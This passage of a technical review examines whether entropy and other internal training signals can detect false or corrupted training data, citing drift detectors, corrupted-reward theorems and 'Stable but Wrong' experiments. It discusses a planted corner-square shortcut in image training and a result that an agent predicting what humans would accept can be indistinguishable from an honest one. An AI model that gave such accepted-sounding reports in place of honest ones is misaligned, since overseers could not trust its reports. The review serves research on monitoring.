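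Here n₀ and n₁ are the lengths of the two parts, n is their sum, and δ limits the rate of false alarms. Suppose the entropy, divided by its maximum, averages 0.10 before a change and 0.30 after it, and δ is 0.01. With 200 values on each side, the limit is 0.245, so the difference of 0.20 doesn't trigger an alarm. With 400 on each side, the limit is 0.178, and the same difference does trigger one. A rise of only 0.05 would need about 6,200 values on each side. A low false-alarm rate therefore means the detector takes a long time to find small changes. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) compares several uncertainty measures as inputs to ADWIN, and describes uncertainty in such detectors as a proxy for the error rate, which a developer can't measure without labels.

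Entropy fails completely as a proxy if the correct labels change and the inputs don't. For example, if a hospital lowers the size at which its doctors call a heart enlarged, the X-rays look the same as before, and a classifier with fixed weights gives each of them the same probabilities. The distribution of entropies doesn't change, so a detector based on entropy has an AUROC of 0.5 and raises alarms only at its false-alarm rate, however many diagnoses are now wrong.

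DataEval recommends the method for monitoring changes in the relation between inputs and labels, but warns that it may miss drift if the model stays confident while its predictions are wrong. The method can detect such a change only if the inputs also change in a way that makes the model less certain. *Concept Drift Detection using Ensemble of Integrally Private Models* (2024) instead monitors disagreement between several networks, since a single network can be confident and wrong. That may help with unfamiliar inputs, but in the hospital example, networks with fixed weights would disagree as much as before.

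A model that is still training has an advantage here, because the new labels change its weights and can change its prediction entropy. However, a change in entropy wouldn't show whether the hospital had corrected an old mistake or introduced a new one.

DataEval also advises developers to keep the reference set separate from the training set, because models are usually more confident about data they have trained on. The entropy log in the digit experiment doesn't meet this condition because it came from training batches.

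### Entropy within a single answer

Another kind of entropy trajectory runs over the steps of one answer from a language model, while the weights stay fixed. *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) uses this trajectory to predict whether the answer is correct. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worked through 300 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K step by step. After each step, the model completed the rest of the solution five times, and Zhao calculated the entropy of the five final answers. The entropy is 0 if all five agree, 0.50 if four agree, and 0.95 if three agree and the other two differ from each other.

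Consider a solution with entropies of 1.33, 0.95, 0.50 and 0, and another with 1.33, 0.50, 0.95 and 0. The total drop is 1.33 in both, but the second contains a rise, which means the model's likely answers became more varied partway through. In Zhao's data, the total drop had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.06), while the number of rises did predict it:

| Rises in entropy | 300 GSM8K problems | All 1,319 GSM8K problems | 500 MATH problems |
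|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% correct | 93.2% | 63.7% |
| One | 50.8% | 86.4% | 43.4% |
| Two | 28.6% (two or more) | 72.3% | 24.2% |
| Three or more | – | 63.9% | 9.7% |

The 28.6% comes from only 14 solutions, four of them correct, so the larger runs are better evidence for the trend. The paper doesn't explain why the same model got 63% of the problems right in the small run and about 90% on the full set. Three further runs of 300 problems gave gaps of 5.2 to 13.8 points between solutions without rises and the rest, compared with 21.9 in the original run, so the direction of the effect looks more reliable than its size.

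Longer solutions have more opportunities for a rise and may belong to harder problems, but the effect remained after Zhao controlled for length and for agreement between three separate solutions. Still, the presence or absence of a rise predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, and 69 of the 221 solutions without a rise were wrong. Selecting the same share of problems by how well three complete solutions agreed gave slightly higher accuracy (70.6% compared with 68.8%) and used a little over half as many tokens.

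*EDIS* provides evidence from token entropy that fluctuation matters. Wrong answers had 1.7 to 3.6 times as many sharp rises in entropy as correct ones. The paper's instability score multiplies the number of rises by one plus the variance of the entropy. A weighted vote among 16 answers to each problem reached 60.6% accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks when the weights were based on this score, compared with 50.9% when they were based on average entropy. The score partly measures answer length, because it counts rises without dividing by length.

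These results resemble the success of checkpoint instability in selective prediction, and they make it more plausible that a trajectory contains information that its average doesn't. But they don't carry over directly to training. When the digit network was trained on false labels, its entropy fell quickly and never visibly rebounded, which would be a sign of reliability under Zhao's rule. *EDIS* also notes that some wrong answers have smooth entropy, and calls them systematic failures. In its preliminary experiments on choosing training samples, verified rewards separate these failures from correct answers, so the instability score doesn't have to.

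### Flat averages and reversed signs

Gamal Eldin (2026), in *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems*, concludes that token entropy can't be used to flag unreliable answers. GPT-4o-mini answered 1,000 problems at each of three levels of difficulty. Its accuracy was 95.0%, 81.9% and 61.8%, but its average token entropy was nearly the same at each level, at 0.172, 0.167 and 0.186 nats.

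Gamal Eldin's data show something narrower, because he compared the averages of whole categories. Within each category, wrong answers could still have higher entropy than correct ones. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) tested individual answers in *Entropy Sentinel* and found that wrong ones often do have higher entropy. On the MATH benchmark, average entropy separated wrong from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.73 for Phi-3.5-mini and 0.77 for an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model. Gamal Eldin also argues that entropy can't be informative because its formula contains no measure of error, but a quantity can correlate with errors without being calculated from them, as confidence does with loss and accuracy on clean data. His experiment is still a useful warning against judging a model's reliability by its average entropy.

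High entropy can have opposite meanings for different models or tasks. In *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that can use extra computation to compare possible actions. Developers usually have agents do this when entropy is high. On FEVER, a fact-checking task, the correlation between entropy and the benefit of extra computation was −0.16 for Phi-3.5 and +0.43 for Llama-3.1. For Qwen3, it was −0.33 on a question-answering task and +0.32 on a programming task. On tasks where entropy was a strong signal, a rule that assumed the wrong sign for this correlation lowered the success rate by 23 to 37 points.

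Their explanation is that a model can be uncertain because it has several workable options, which extra computation can compare, or because it lacks the evidence it needs, in which case more computation may make its answer worse. In their simplified model, if the correlation is +0.4 in the first situation and −0.4 in the second, the overall correlation is about +0.2 when 25% of cases are of the second kind and −0.2 when 75% are. This experiment measures the benefit of computation, so it doesn't show that the link between entropy and correctness also changes sign. But a training set can also mix causes of uncertainty, such as hard images and random label errors.

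### Calibration on data of known quality

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro train a small classifier for each model instead of applying a fixed rule to entropy. They summarise each answer's entropy trajectory with statistics such as its mean, maximum and spread, and train the classifier on answers known to be right or wrong. They then average the classifier's predictions on a new set of questions to estimate the model's accuracy on that set.

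Training on one easy and one very hard benchmark gave estimates for eight other benchmarks that were off by an average of 3 percentage points for Phi-3.5-mini but 15 for GPT-OSS 20B. Training on two moderately difficult benchmarks gave larger errors for every model. No single entropy statistic was always best. For Phi-3.5-mini, the tenth percentile had an AUROC of 0.82 on MATH but 0.71 on GSM8K, where the mean did better. The researchers advise checking the method on each model before relying on it.

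A monitor for training data would need a similar calibration. A developer could repeat a training run with known label errors and choose the entropy statistic and threshold that best separate these runs from clean ones. The area under the margin method already uses deliberately mislabelled examples in a similar way. The added errors would have to resemble the real ones, because a monitor tuned on random errors would probably miss consistent ones.

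## Consistent falsehood that leaves no internal trace

Calibrating a monitor on known errors helps only if the real errors affect training differently from correct data, and some errors don't. A model could receive exactly the same data in two situations, one where the data is true and one where it is false. The two training runs would then be identical, so no internal signal could show which situation the model is in.

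### The identical-data argument

Suppose a company trains a network to choose a parcel's weight class from a photograph, and all the labels come from one scale. The scale might be accurate, or it might read 25% too high, so that a parcel recorded at 1.25 kg really weighs 1 kg. Suppose also that the photographs and recorded weights are the same in both cases. A network that learns the labels perfectly will be right if the scale is accurate, but wrong about most parcels if it reads too high.

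The argument needs four premises:

1. The two worlds supply the same inputs and labels in the same order, but the truth differs.
2. The learner is the same in both, with the same program, starting weights and random seed.
3. Each update depends only on the current weights, the data and the random numbers that the seed produces.
4. The monitor has access only to the training run, meaning the data, the weights and anything computed from them.

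By the third premise, the weights follow a rule θ_{t+1} = F(θ_t, d_t, ξ_t), where d_t is the data at step t and ξ_t the random numbers. The weights start out equal in both worlds, and if they are equal at one step, they are equal at the next, so they are equal at every step. The probabilities, the entropy, its slope and variance, the loss and the gradients are then also equal at every step. The monitor therefore gives the same result in both worlds, and that result is wrong in one of them.

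Both worlds only need to produce every possible dataset with the same probability; the individual images can differ. A monitor that raises an alarm in 80% of the runs with false data then also raises one in 80% of the runs with true data, and its AUROC is 0.5. Longer windows or an ensemble of networks don't change this. In reinforcement learning, the argument holds if both worlds return the same observations and rewards for each action, because the agent then takes the same actions in both.

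The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, extends the point to worlds whose data differs. The entropy trajectory depends only on the data and on random numbers unrelated to the truth, so it can't contain more information about the data's reliability than the data does. Logging entropy may make a contradiction in the data much easier to notice, but it can't add evidence that the data lacks. A pretrained model is a partial exception, since its weights contain information from other data.

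The argument allows false and correct labels for the same images to lead to different entropy, because those are different datasets. It also allows an observer to notice a change. In the digit experiment, the labels changed after 6,000 steps, which could affect the entropy. An observer might be able to tell from the entropy when the change happened, but not which phase was false, because the same sequence of labels would also occur if the early labels were right and the later ones wrong. That could be the case, for instance, if the developer wanted the network to learn a code in which a 3 counts as an 8.

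### The identifiability proposition of January 2026

In *Learning to Trust Experience*, Zhang and colleagues state their argument about momentary signals as a formal proposition. They claim that, under the conditions set out earlier, a learner that relies only on such signals in some cases settles on systematically false beliefs and can't correct them without outside labels of reliability.

This is an existence claim, and the identical-data argument supports it. But that argument also shows that signals gathered over a long period fail in the same cases, so the failure of momentary signals is no evidence that an internal record would succeed there. Zhang and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the gap "highlights the potential value" of evidence from slower changes in learning.

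Such evidence can help when single experiences look alike but long sequences don't. Suppose a truthful source sets each reward to 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin, while a misleading one alternates between 0 and 1 from a random starting point. Any single reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1 under both sources, but after 20 rewards the alternation is obvious. A signal that responded to this pattern could distinguish the sources, but no signal could do so if the full sequences had the same distribution.

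Zhang and colleagues contrast noisy but unbiased feedback with steady falsehood. Variance alone distinguishes these two, but steady falsehood is harder to tell from steady truth because both have low variance.

### Theorems on corrupted rewards

The mathematics for reinforcement learning is older. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models an environment in which every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. The paper measures an agent's regret, or how much less true reward it collects than the best policy for that environment.

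Their first theorem pairs each world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, a true reward of r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. Suppose an agent has 100 steps to divide between state A, where it observes a reward of 0.9 per step, and state B, where it observes 0.2. If these rewards are true, spending all 100 steps in A yields 90, and spending them all in B yields 20. In the mirror world, A yields 10 and B yields 80. An agent that always chooses A therefore has a regret of 0 in one world and 70 in the other. Splitting its time equally minimizes its worst-case regret, which is then 35 in both worlds.

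If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. This includes policies that weight experiences by trust, because the trust weight is a function of what the agent has observed. But this is a worst-case bound, so a trust weight could still help in many ordinary environments.

Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since allowing every corruption function leaves no connection between observed and true rewards. They therefore made the problem easier by assuming that only q states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. Even then, for any q above 1, they constructed a set of worlds with an average regret per step of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, this is 0.9 out of a possible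 1.

That result applies to an agent that maximises observed reward. For almost any prior beliefs, it also applies to a Bayesian agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward. In both cases, the agent learns about a state's reward only by visiting that state, so truthful rewards in other states don't contradict the false one.

The problem becomes solvable when the agent can learn about a state from other states. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards if it receives reports on each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. If q = 2, five reports are enough, because at least three are true and so the majority is right. A human who evaluates recordings of the agent in a secure laboratory could provide the safe reports. Without a limit on corruption, relying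 on the majority fails, because all the reports might be false in a consistent way.

An agent can also limit the harm without finding the corrupt states. Everitt and colleagues analysed one that picks at random among states with high observed reward instead of taking the highest. Under the same easy conditions, with at most 0.1% of states corrupt, its average regret is at most about 0.06.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about training AI systems to report their beliefs honestly. An agent that reports what it believes can behave exactly like one that predicts which answers humans would accept, even if all the feedback in training is correct. No strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can therefore guarantee an honest agent. Inspecting the agents might still help because the two differ internally, whereas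 in the identical-data argument there is no internal difference to find.

### Stable but Wrong

In *Stable but Wrong* (version dated 29 October 2026), sole author Zhipeng Zhang shows that a model can move far from the truth while its training looks healthy. Zhang calls a learner "stable but wrong" if its training is stable by a criterion suited to the task but the result stays systematically displaced from an external standard.

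The fine-tuning experiment with answers multiplied by 1.25 used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, problems from GSM8K, and LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. The training loss fell from 0.237 to 0.007, while accuracy on the affected kind of problem, measured against the original answers, fell from 67% to about 6%. In a second experiment, the model's own answers periodically determined whether the next stage of training used correct or false solutions. Loss and accuracy both fell in this experiment too.

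A shop that wanted a 25% sales tax added to the answers in this experiment could supply exactly the same training file. The training run would be identical, and the shop would consider it a success.

#### What the loss implies about entropy

*Stable but Wrong* tracks the loss, not the entropy, but we can infer an upper limit on the entropy from the loss. If p is the probability the model gives to the next token in the training text, the loss on that token is −ln p. The remaining probability, r = 1 − p, adds most to the entropy when all the other tokens share it equally. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the entropy is therefore at most

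h(r) + r ln(V − 1),

where h(r) is again the entropy of an event with probability r.

An average loss of 0.007 means that r averages at most 1 − e^(−0.007), or about 0.007. The upper limit on entropy is a concave function of r, so spreading the same total r unevenly over the tokens can't raise the average limit. With 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the average entropy is at most 0.042 + 0.083, or about 0.125 nats, out of a possible 11.9. A monitor that flagged high average entropy would therefore have found very little at the end of training.

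This inference doesn't prove that entropy fell during training, because the same formula allows an average entropy of up to 3.03 nats at the initial loss of 0.237. It also applies only to the average over the training tokens. If the altered number takes up two tokens in a solution of 100, all of the loss could come from those two. Each would then have a loss of 0.35 and a probability of 0.70, and its entropy would be about 0.61 nats if one alternative had the remaining probability. A developer could check this by logging entropy on the final answers separately.

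#### Chest X-rays and the choice of cue

In the chest X-ray experiment, all the labels were correct, but the view direction always matched the diagnosis in the 275 training images. The network correctly classified 98.2% of the test images that followed this pattern, but only 39.6% of the 53 that broke it.

If the network had used only the view, and recognised it as reliably as the matching images suggest, it would have got about 2% of those 53 images right. It therefore probably used some signs of disease as well. The two cues point to different answers on these images, so the network may have been less certain about them. But the training set contained no such images, so an entropy log from training would not have recorded any such uncertainty.

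In a proposition, *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) explains why the training data couldn't determine which cue was the correct one. It considers two worlds with the same two-class data. In one, the first cue defines the correct answer and the second is a shortcut, and in the other the roles are reversed. On inputs where the cues conflict, any classifier's accuracies in the two worlds add up to 1. The X-ray network classified 21 of the 53 conflicting images correctly by diagnosis. If the hospital had wanted it to identify the view instead, its answers would have been correct for the other 32 (60.4%).

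#### The minimal theorem

Appendix G of *Stable but Wrong* proves that stable training and correctness can separate even in a very simple model. The learner updates its parameters by

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η(∇L(θ_t) + b_t),

where L is the loss for the true task, η is the learning rate, and b_t is an error in the update. The theorem assumes that L is strongly convex, which means it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and that η is small enough for ordinary gradient descent to converge steadily. If b_t approaches a constant b other than zero, the learner converges to the single point where ∇L(θ) = −b. The gradient is zero at the true optimum, so the two points differ.

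For example, let L(θ) = ½(θ − 3)², with b = 1 and η = 0.1. The true optimum is 3, but the learner converges to 2. If it starts at 0, its first updates are 0.2, 0.18 and 0.162. Without the error they would be 0.3, 0.27 and 0.243. In both cases, each update is 10% smaller than the one before, so the shrinking updates don't reveal the error.

The proof adds the term bθ to a bowl-shaped loss, which tilts the loss without changing its curvature. If the tilted loss described the task the developer wanted, an error-free learner would make exactly the same updates and be right. Zhang concludes that stable loss, small gradients or small updates can't guarantee that a learner is near the truth. Real neural networks don't have a bowl-shaped loss, and the paper presents the theorem only as proof that this state can exist, not as evidence of how often it occurs.

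#### Rewards and recovery

Zhang trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO for a million steps on true rewards, then subtracted 1 from every reward. The true return fell by 30% to 42%, depending on how long the subtraction lasted, and the training logs showed no numerical failure. The standard Hopper task gives the robot 1 point per step for staying upright, so the subtraction cancels exactly that incentive. When a fall ends the episode, a constant change to the reward can change the goal.

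Zhang also tested whether damage lasts by flipping the sign of each advantage with probability 0.7 in another set of runs. After 250,000 steps of flipping, half a million steps of correct training recovered 92% of the return that Hopper had lost. After a million steps of flipping, the same amount of correct training recovered only 10%. This could be lasting damage or too little time to relearn, since the agent had lost almost all its skill by then and the recovery phase was only half as long as the original training. Training a new agent for half a million steps would show how much of the shortfall is due to lack of time. The damage was also visible in the true return, so it wasn't the hidden kind that the digit experiment was meant to demonstrate.

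### How the group's position changed

In January 2026, *Learning to Trust Experience* required evidence of reliability to come from inside the learner and rejected external labels as incompatible with autonomy. In February, Zhang and colleagues published *Stable but Wrong: When More Data Degrades Scientific Conclusions*, which argues that statistical inference can converge smoothly and pass the usual diagnostic checks while the observations become less reliable in a way the inference can't detect. In that situation, the paper argues, more data makes the conclusions worse.

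A biased instrument illustrates part of the problem. Suppose it reads 0.1 too high, and single readings have a standard deviation of 1. With 100 readings, a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.2 to each side of the average and usually contains the true value. With 10,000 readings, the interval extends only about 0.02 to each side and almost never contains the true value, because more readings reduce the random error but not the bias.

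The first version of the paper with the fine-tuning experiment followed in March and proposed inferring reliability from learning dynamics. The October version gives external evidence a much larger role and concludes that reliability "must be judged against external objectives as well as internal training dynamics". So the group described the limits of internal diagnostics both before and after the March proposal.

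### Assumptions that restore some power

The identical-data argument requires two possible worlds. If a developer knows something that rules one out, entropy may become useful again, though what it can detect depends on that knowledge.

If the developer knows that the early training data is true and that the correct labels never change, any later contradiction must come from false data. When the 3s in a training set suddenly carry the label 8, entropy could rise briefly, as it does when labels are corrected, and so reveal the start of the corruption, though the loss shows it much more clearly. Entropy returns to normal once the network has learned the false rule, so monitoring that starts after that will miss the corruption. The inference also fails if the correct labels do change, as when doctors adopt a new definition of a disease.

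The entropy on a clear 3 is the same whether 10% or 90% of the 3s are labeled 8, so a developer can tell which labels to distrust only by assuming that most are right. Similarly, in the experiments with flipped advantages, the signs conflict equally often at flip rates of 30% and 70%. On Hopper, however, a million steps lowered the return by 21% at the 30% rate and by 98% at the 70% rate. On Walker2d, the 30% rate did no harm, while the 70% rate again destroyed nearly all the return.

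The clean majority must also be about the same question as the false data to contradict it. If every 3 is labeled 8 and all the other digits are labeled correctly, about 90% of the dataset is clean, but nothing in it contradicts the false labels. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues about a few corrupt states holds for the same reason.

Random labels contradict each other, which keeps entropy high, but ambiguous images with correct labels also keep it high. Entropy well above zero is therefore evidence of label errors only if the developer knows that the images are clear.

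Even high entropy wouldn't show how much the corruption harms accuracy. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang changed the labels of car images with probability 0.5 in two ways. After 50 epochs of random changes, accuracy on cars was 92.7%. When the changes depended on the network's current predictions, accuracy averaged 23.0%, with large differences between runs. If the random changes were spread equally over the nine other classes, the entropy on cars at the optimum would be 1.79 nats. The prediction-dependent changes make the correct label compete with one other label at a time, so the entropy should be closer to 0.69 nats, even though these changes reduced accuracy more.

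*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves that labels from a single annotator generally don't determine a classifier's calibration error against the true labels. Suppose an annotator labels 70% of a group of patients "ill". Perhaps the annotator is always right and 70% are ill. Or perhaps 75% are ill, and the annotator recognises 90% of them but also labels 10% of the healthy patients "ill", which again gives 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 70%. A classifier that gives each patient a 70% chance of illness is perfectly calibrated in the first case and off by five percentage points in the second.

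A second annotator can introduce a contradiction into consistently mislabeled data. If one person labels every 3 as an 8, another labels them correctly, and the network trains equally on both sets, its entropy on a clear 3 tends towards 0.69 nats instead of 0. Entropy could then show which images the annotators disagree about, although comparing their labels would show this directly. Deciding which annotator is right requires a trusted source or a majority of independent sources.

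### Checks from outside the training run

A small external check may be enough to detect widespread errors. About a fifth of the labels in the first phase of the digit experiment were false, so the chance of finding no false label among 21 random images from that phase would be 0.8²¹, or less than 1%. Errors confined to a small part of the data need a more targeted check.

Zhang tested targeted checks in a simulation of scientific discovery. A statistical model searched a five-dimensional space for the location with the highest value, starting with 32 observations and adding 300 more. The space contained a broad region A with fairly high values and a narrow, remote region B with higher ones. In 19 of 20 runs, the model settled on A. Zhang excluded the other run, which found a third region that was also better than A.

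Each of the 19 remaining runs had a twin environment where the 332 observations were the same but A really was better than B. As in the identical-data argument, the model's predictions and uncertainty were therefore the same in both environments, although its conclusion was wrong in the original and right in the twin.

New observations from region B distinguished the environments where the model was wrong from their twins, where it was right. In the environments where it was wrong, one accurate observation from B corrected 13 of the 19 conclusions, two corrected 16, and five corrected all 19. Five or ten accurate observations from random locations corrected none. In the twin environments, the model never changed its conclusion after a check.

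Zhang had chosen regions A and B for comparison in advance, could look up the true values, and had selected runs in which the model preferred A. As the paper points out, the success rate of 19 out of 19 is therefore for correcting a known error, not discovering an unknown one. The model's error came from a search that had neglected B rather than from falsified observations.

The model's uncertainty may still help decide where to look, because it is usually higher where observations are sparse. In a related experiment with 20 pairs of runs, Zhang chose two of every ten new observations by uncertainty and novelty. The search covered a wider range in 17 pairs, but its average final reward fell from 0.371 to 0.328. The experiment did not measure whether the wider search corrected more errors.

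Zhang ran a similar check on an image classifier after adding a faint square to one corner of every car image during training, which lowered the network's accuracy on cars without the square to 48.3%. To test whether the network was relying on the square, Zhang added it to 9,000 images of other things. The network changed its answer for 33.5% of them, compared with 1.2% for a copy saved before the square was introduced. This test needs no labels, but it requires someone to suspect the square beforehand.

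Knowing the shortcut also let Zhang weaken it with 50 extra training examples. About half showed ordinary cars, and the rest showed other objects with the square, correctly labeled. The share of changed answers fell to 10.1%, and accuracy on cars rose to 80.5%. With the same 50 images but no square, the share fell only to about 25%.
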